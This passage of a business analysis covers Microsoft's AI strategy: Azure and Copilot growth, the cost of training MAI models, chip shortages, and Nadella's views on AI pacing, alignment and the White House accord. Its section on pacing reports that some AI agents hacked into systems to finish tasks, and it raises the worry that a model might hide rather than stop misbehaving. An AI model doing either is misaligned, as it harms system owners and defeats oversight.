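Azure's growth was speeding up, from 43 percent in the previous quarter. Nadella reported in his annual letter, covered in Open Magazine's *Microsoft’s AI strategy*, that Azure's yearly revenue was above $100 billion and that Microsoft 365 Copilot had more than 30 million paid seats.

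Copilot use was growing quickly too. Nadella said that daily users rose nearly 50 percent in the quarter and more than fivefold in a year (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). The number of customers with more than 50,000 seats rose more than eightfold. Microsoft gave no new total for users. Some other figures were weaker. 格隆汇 reports that growth in commercial Microsoft 365 seats slowed from 7 to 5 percent, and that the value of new commercial orders fell 12 percent from a quarter that had included one very large Azure contract.

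All this is good evidence that Microsoft can put AI in front of people who already use its software, but very weak evidence of demand for MAI. The quarter ended seven weeks before Microsoft released its November models, and the headline results don't separate MAI from everything else. Azure's revenue also includes ordinary servers, storage and other companies' models.

Nadella said that 90 percent of Copilot queries used auto mode, which picks the model for the user. Microsoft can therefore move a large share of queries to MAI without persuading users to choose it. This helps Microsoft, but even if MAI's share of Copilot traffic rose to half, that would be weak evidence that customers prefer it.

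According to 格隆汇, Hood said that prices for tokens from high-quality models had been higher than expected, which helped the quarter's results. Those were probably mostly OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If so, Azure did well partly because customers were willing to pay for better models, even though Microsoft defends its own model-building strategy by arguing that customers often don't need them.

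MAI may lower Microsoft's costs before it raises sales. Operating income grew slightly faster than revenue, and cheaper models might have helped, but so might many other things in a company this size. A better test will come in May 2027, when the price of MAI-Code-2 doubles. If developers who can freely pick another model keep using it at about four-fifths of the cost of GPT-6.1 Sol, they probably want it for more than the discount. Microsoft could also publish MAI's share of the tokens it sells on Foundry, where customers choose their own models.

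### Who gets the chips

Microsoft made $45.2 billion of capital investments in the quarter. 陆 reports that about three-quarters went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, and that the company added 24 data centres. Microsoft expected to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter. Chips lose their value within a few years, so the company needs customers for them soon. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Nadella as saying "we're not going to have this movie end well" without growth across the whole economy.

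For now Microsoft is short of computing capacity. Hood said in October that demand still exceeded supply, and that some capacity Microsoft was getting from other companies would arrive late. According to Stanciuc, Microsoft executives told Business Insider in July that the shortage was so severe that the company served Copilot before Azure customers. Yet it was raising its cloud sales quotas by 30 percent at the same time.

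By October, engineers had freed some capacity and directed it to Foundry. Much of that capacity came from running models more efficiently, regardless of who made them. In the spring, Microsoft had told investors that it had increased the throughput of Copilot's most-used models by 40 percent, which means the same work needs about 29 percent fewer chips.

MAI competes with Copilot and Azure for chips, but a rough calculation suggests that its training runs are not a big burden. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 on about 16,000 chips for 38 days, or 14.6 million chip-hours. Assuming it could have rented out each chip for $5 an hour, it gave up about $73 million in revenue. Suleyman estimates that OpenAI's comparable run took four times as much computing power, which would be worth about $290 million at the same price. The difference is less than half a percent of what Microsoft invested in a single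 quarter.

So the cost of a single training run can't be keeping Microsoft from catching up. The expensive parts must be the experiments beforehand, the reinforcement learning afterwards, and having enough chips free in the same place at the same time. Saving computing power matters much more as models grow. A run 1,000 times the size of MAI-Base-2's, the kind of increase Suleyman talks about, would cost $73 billion at that price, and using a fifth of the computing power would save $58 billion.

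Microsoft partly caused the shortage itself. According to SemiAnalysis, which calls the episode a "fumble", the company sharply slowed its data-centre construction and its commitments to OpenAI after leading in AI in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI then signed large contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon, Google and others during 2025.

Nadella presents the strategy as discipline. In October 2025, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, he said Microsoft was willing to turn down business that was too concentrated and had to fund its own research and models because they would set it apart in the long run. The following June, 卜 reports, he told Thompson that a cloud company can't depend on one AI lab as its main customer because the labs will eventually build their own infrastructure. A year after the first remark, he said that relying on "like four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you"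 is not a business.

He has a point about the risk, but Microsoft's order book suggests that the company hasn't escaped it. The two explanations are also compatible, since Microsoft may have been right to avoid building everything for OpenAI and still have built too little for everyone else.

### What investors and others made of it

Investors have so far paid more attention to Azure than to MAI. Microsoft's shares rose 1.08 percent on 15 October, the day it announced MAI-Base-2, then fell 0.47 percent in after-hours trading. Ehsan calls this a quiet response for a company worth $4 trillion and thinks investors were waiting for proof. He doubts that one model can soon make much difference to earnings, since Microsoft's AI business was already bringing in more than $37 billion a year.

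After Microsoft reported results two weeks later, its shares briefly rose almost 6 percent, then lost part of the gain. Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*, links the rise to earnings and Azure's growth. Investors may still see value in MAI but expect it to save money gradually, and a day's share price is a poor guide to anything that takes years.

Developers were mostly cautious about the November models until independent tests appeared. Before Ignite, Wayne Roye, who runs the New York Microsoft reseller Troinet, told Millward that he saw more value in repeatable systems with measurable results than in specialised agents customised for each organisation. This supports Nadella's case, because a cheap model makes most sense for repetitive, measurable work. It is less encouraging for Microsoft's plan to help each customer tune its own model.

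The most common criticism is that the strategy suits Microsoft a little too well. Hunt made this point about Nadella's December essay, while also thinking the essay had some merit. The timing supports the suspicion. Kahn (2026) describes Microsoft's engineers in January as being in a race and writes that "they are behind." By June, Nadella was predicting that the industry's next phase would rely more on cheaper models (Hess, 2026). Microsoft released its first reasoning model, a mid-sized one, that month.

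The argument can be right even though it suits Microsoft, because the break-even calculations for routine work don't depend on who does them. Microsoft's interests are also more mixed than the criticism implies. It earns more on Foundry when customers buy expensive tokens, and it receives a share of OpenAI's revenue. Buyers should be most sceptical about Copilot in Office, the product Hunt had in mind, because fixed prices per seat let Microsoft keep the savings.

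### Nadella on the pace of AI

Microsoft's lag also affects how to interpret its position on slowing AI down. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced models. Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* reports that Nadella responded by backing deliberate pacing, stronger safeguards, wider access to AI, and governance that involved more than a few companies.

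Nadella gave his reasons on the All-In podcast that month. Some AI agents had been hacking into systems to complete their tasks, and he compared this to a database bug. If a bug could lose customers' data, the engineers would have to stop and fix it, and he thought a frontier lab that found an equivalent fault should do the same. 林易's *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* (2026) reports that Nadella also called for independent testing and continuous monitoring that others could audit. But he said the most important thing about the pace of AI was to spread the technology widely, which he thought required competition among many kinds of models.

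In October he sounded less sure that these were ordinary bugs. According to IT之家, he told the podcast 20VC that he had changed his mind about alignment in the past year. He used to assume it would take care of itself as models became more capable, but now thought it might be a harder and different kind of problem. If so, the database comparison is too reassuring. Engineers who fix a database can usually test whether it still loses data, but it may be much harder to tell whether a model has stopped misbehaving or is only misbehaving less visibly.

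Nadella was blunter at DealBook, where he also defended the lag. Constantin (2026), in *Satya Nadella at DealBook*, quotes him as saying of alignment, "If it doesn't happen, we are in a world of hurt." He also warned that outages will become more likely as AI finds more software bugs.

If Nadella is now right, a follower can't count on alignment becoming easier while it waits, so it would have to do the work itself or learn how from the leaders. Microsoft has at least published its aims, though these don't show how its models behave. 陆 reports that a September code of conduct for MAI models says they should not resist or evade human control, pursue goals of their own, or go beyond what they have been authorised to do.

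### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord's voluntary steps include strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee at each company to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

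Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nadella attended the lunch where the chief executives agreed to it, and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had drafted it. The accord sets no penalties or timetable. A lack of frontier models is unlikely to explain why Microsoft did not sign, since Nvidia, which is mainly a chip maker, did.

Microsoft's absence doesn't seem to reflect opposition either. According to Constantin, Nadella wrote in his December essay that he welcomed the accord and the coordination with its task force, the SI Force. He called the pace of AI "the right debate to have" because the industry doesn't understand well enough how to scale models while keeping them aligned and safe. He thought this mattered more as AI moved into cybersecurity, cryptography and biology. Even so, the six signatories have made a public promise about audits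 and board oversight that Microsoft hasn't made under the accord.

His support for pacing, like his case for cheaper models, could be criticized as convenient for Microsoft. If the leading labs slow down and Microsoft doesn't, it catches up without having to speed up. But a slowdown would also leave Microsoft with fewer new models to sell, so it has a reason to oppose one too.

Microsoft has still been included in policy discussions about frontier models while trailing the leading labs. *‘Baffling’* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that reviewed the White House's framework for vetting frontier models before release. The White House did not plan to publish the framework.

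Nadella assigns different duties to companies that build models and companies that use them. He says a lab that finds a serious fault should stop and fix it. On 10 October he wrote that companies using AI should treat a model as a possible insider threat and design their safeguards as if it were already compromised. He wanted people to stay in control, with reliable systems around models whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, and he wanted new industry standards where existing ones fall short. Microsoft both builds and uses models, so by his account it has both sets of duties.
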